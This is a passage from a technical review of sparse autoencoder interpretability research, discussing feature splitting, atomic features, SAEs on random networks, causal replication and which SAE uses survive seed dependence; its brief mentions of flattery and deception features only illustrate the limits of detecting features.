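Novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and that their error did not come only from coarse versions of the right features. They do not strictly show that the largest SAE is incomplete, but nothing in the sequence suggests a size at which new latents stop appearing. The cosine cut-off for calling a latent novel is also rough. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma, and at that cosine only 16% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

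Some groups linked one latent in the larger SAE to several in the smaller one, the opposite of feature splitting. This is expected from the blue square example, because the direction midway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

Leask and colleagues then looked for such combinations directly. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a large SAE to write each vector as a sum of a few directions. The meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Its directions also resembled latents in smaller SAEs trained on the model itself.

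This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds, but weaker evidence about what the model uses. "Famous scientist from Germany" also describes Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck must be in other directions or in the part that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct. Related concepts may also have similar vectors because they appear in similar texts, even if the model doesn't build one from the others. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, with its own size and sparsity settings, so its directions are not obviously more basic than the latents it divides. A more direct test would be to remove the "Germany" part of the Einstein vector and check whether the model still predicts his birthplace correctly.

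Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They doubt that training ever larger SAEs will find them, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues take the opposite view of scale. They assume that a model's representation of every input is exactly a sparse sum of features from one fixed list. They call these features atomic because they are efficient. Under the conditions of their uniqueness theorem, no other dictionary that fits exactly is both as small and as sparse.

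They explain the idea with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word each time. But describing a tree alone would then take "sidewalktree" plus another invented word, "nosidewalk". Someone who has to describe many different scenes does better with "tree" and "sidewalk" as separate words.

The blue square example shows where this position differs from that of Leask and colleagues. Suppose blue has strength a and square has strength b. A single latent for the combination reconstructs the vector with a squared error of at least (a − b)²/2. If the strengths are always equal, the error is zero and the compound is as accurate as the pair. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the error is 0.125, which is 10% of the squared length. The theory requires strengths to vary independently, in which case the compound is less accurate than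 the pair. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely the strengths of related features vary in real text.

The theory also predicts that feature splitting is temporary. In a small SAE, one latent covers a general concept. In a medium one, the general concept disappears into specific compounds, and in a large one it returns alongside its parts. Peng and colleagues found this in SAEs for Google's embedding model Gemini Embedding 2. The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter prefix on which the latent for "starts with a" was active:

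| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium SAE, other latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. The largest SAE could also have four times as many active latents per text as the other two. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs to the same limit, the dip disappeared, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from setting this limit too low.

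That remedy is hard to reconcile with the seed experiments. If a tight limit on active features were also the main reason that runs with different seeds disagree, raising k should make them agree more, but in Pythia and GPT-2 it made them agree less. The right k for GPT-2 could still be 32 or lower, but a TopK SAE with k = 32 leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained, and that variance would then have to come from features that the dictionary is too small to include.

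The falling overlap in larger dictionaries is less of a problem for the theory than it looks. Suppose the frequency of features follows a power law, with the i-th most common feature occurring in proportion to i^(−α). For a dictionary of m latents, Peng and colleagues can guarantee the recovery of a number of features proportional to

$$m^{1-1/\alpha}$$

With α = 2, the guaranteed number of features is the square root of the dictionary size m. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 latents multiplies m by 32 but the guaranteed number by only 5.7, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary falls by the same factor. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly found this pattern, with more features recurring in total but a smaller percentage of the dictionary. The theory is therefore compatible with the seed results but hard to refute with them. Simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

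The evidence has other limits. The main tests vary the dictionary size and the text, not the seed alone. Peng and colleagues split the latents of smaller SAEs into atoms taken from the latents of their largest SAE, which assumes that those latents are the final units. They also studied embedding models, whose final output is the embedding vector. Atomic features are defined here as the units of an efficient description, so a model need not compute with them. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

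They also compared SAEs for Gemini's embedding model and one from Nvidia, each with 131,072 latents. About 11,000 latents in each SAE, or 8%, had a counterpart in the other with an activity correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Features that appear in both models can't be accidents of one model's weights. But both models may have learned them because people write about bearings and tariffs, in which case the features reflect the text as much as either model.

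### Networks that have learned nothing

One way to separate the model's contribution from the text's is to study an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had all their weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, others kept the learned token vectors, and others used Pythia's original weights from before training. The researchers used EleutherAI's pipeline to explain and score 100 latents from each SAE.

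In many settings the latents of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was clear for the smallest models and narrower for the larger ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers.

The result is less surprising because a word still enters a random network as the same vector each time, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. An SAE can find the word's direction, and "active on the word *bearing*" is then a correct explanation of the feature. Heap and colleagues confirmed this with a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, which scored close to chance.

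The latents of trained and random models did differ in how widely their activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not grow, so most of their latents probably respond to one or a few tokens.

A good explanation score therefore doesn't guarantee that the fifth condition is met. This matters for the unstable latents in GPT-2, because word fragments like "cran" are the kind of feature an SAE could find in a network that has learned nothing.

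Reproducibility does better on this test, since the share of stable latents collapsed in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2. That supports recurrence as a sign that a dictionary reflects learning. But the result compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that any single latent reflects learning. One could test a single latent by looking for another that is active on the same tokens in an SAE for the random network. If one exists, the original latent probably tracks the text, whether or not it recurs.

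### The same effect from different latents

For the fourth condition, a causal role, a finding might replicate even when the latents do not. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) make this claim in *PHYSSAE* for physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. Each network takes a position x and a time t and outputs the solution u(x, t) to one of six equations. Patil et al. trained three networks per equation and, on the last hidden layer of each network, three SAEs with 512 latents each.

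The SAEs agreed very little. After Hungarian matching, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, and only 1% to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7. But Patil and colleagues report that removing a latent aligned with a physical quantity changed the solution in a concentrated region, and that this property was stable. On average, 80% of a latent's effect fell within 32% of the grid, compared with 59% of the grid for a principal component.

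The experiment does not establish as much as this suggests. The output is a linear function of the last layer, so the effect of removing latent k is

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k)$$

The factor in brackets is the same at every point, so the region of the effect is the region where the latent is active. ReLU latents are off at most points, while a principal component is almost never exactly zero, so latents would have smaller regions than principal components even if they meant nothing.

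The controls are unconvincing too. Patil and colleagues compared each aligned latent with others of similar average activity, and for four of the six equations the aligned latent was less concentrated than the controls. The stability they report is across seeds of the network, not of the SAE. They say the standard deviation is below 0.05 for four equations, but they list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33 in their results.

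The idea itself is still plausible because, when the output is a single number, a decoder vector with 128 entries affects it only through one number, W_out d_k. Two latents that point in different directions can therefore have identical effects if they are active at the same points. This can happen less easily in a language model, because its later layers depend on many more directions. In Li's experiments on vision encoders, every pair of latents that counted as interchangeable had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. To show that a causal finding holds with a different dictionary, a researcher would have to repeat the intervention with latents from separately trained SAEs and compare the effects.

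### Four responses

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and compare finding features to dividing that space into categories, which can be divided further. This view fits most of the evidence, including the compounds that Leask and colleagues found. It is harder to reconcile with the latents that recur in 95% of runs. If the divisions were only a matter of convenience, it would be surprising for so many runs to make the same ones, and for this agreement to disappear when the network is random. The activations clearly support some divisions better than others.

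Lewis Smith doubts the assumption behind the search for a model's features, which is that everything the model represents is a feature with its own direction. If this strong hypothesis is true, a complete list of features would amount to an understanding of the model. A weaker hypothesis is that many things have directions and others may not. Latents that recur across seeds support the weaker hypothesis. The seed experiments don't refute the strong one, since poor training could also explain their results, but its supporters would have expected different seeds to find the same features.

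Others expect better training to find canonical features. Peng and colleagues hope that scale and a well-chosen k will achieve this, and Gerasimov and colleagues want methods that recover individual features inside the subspaces that runs already share. The artificial data give this view some support, because the true features in those data could be recovered by other means. A convincing success on a real model would require that separate runs agree without a constraint that forces them to, that larger dictionaries add latents without breaking up the old ones, and that interventions work.

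A fourth group looks for units in the network's own parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders give this some support, because most of the latents that copy a neuron recurred across seeds and few of the others did. Neurons are a natural reference point because they do not change with the researcher's choices. But many neurons are polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues' way around this is to train a model with sparse neurons from the start, which has so far worked only at small scale. Reading the weights directly can also be difficult. Patil and colleagues cite a study of a physics-informed network whose weights looked like random matrices, with no visible trace of the physics.

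### Which uses survive

Many uses of SAEs do not need canonical units. The difference lies in whether a conclusion depends on the latents a run found or on those it did not find:

| Use | What it depends on | Effect of seed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for | Some latents being meaningful | Small, and further runs may find more |
| Changing behaviour by adding or removing a direction | The measured effect of that direction | Small, since the direction exists whatever other runs find |
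| Comparing training methods by average scores | Averages over many latents | Small if the comparison covers several seeds |
| Counting a model's features on a topic | One fixed list | Serious, as the count changes with the seed and the size |
| Comparing two models through their dictionaries | A missing latent meaning a missing feature | Serious without a comparison of two seeds on one model |
| Claiming that a model lacks a feature | A complete list | Severe |

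Differences between SAEs can be mistaken for differences between models. Suppose a latent for flattery appears in the SAE for a newly trained version of a model but not in the SAE for the old version. With an overlap of 42% between seeds, more than half of the latents would lack a counterpart even if the two versions were identical. Researchers can measure how many differences the seed alone produces by training a second SAE on the old version with a different seed. They can then check whether the flattery direction was already present in the old version's activations.

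Claims that a model lacks a feature are the hardest to defend. Training more dictionaries helps if some runs find the feature, but it can take many. A feature with a 5% chance of appearing in any one dictionary has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten, and it takes 59 dictionaries to reach 95%. More runs don't help if the training objective always hides the feature, for example by absorbing it into more specific latents.

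For a concept that someone can name, a better method than training a dictionary is to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on the activations. If a well-trained classifier cannot find the concept, that is some evidence that the model does not represent it at that layer, at least in a form the classifier can read. This method doesn't work for a concept nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to label. Dictionaries can miss such a concept too. If a feature for an unforeseen kind of deception had a 5% chance of appearing in each dictionary, ten dictionaries would all miss it about 60% of the time.
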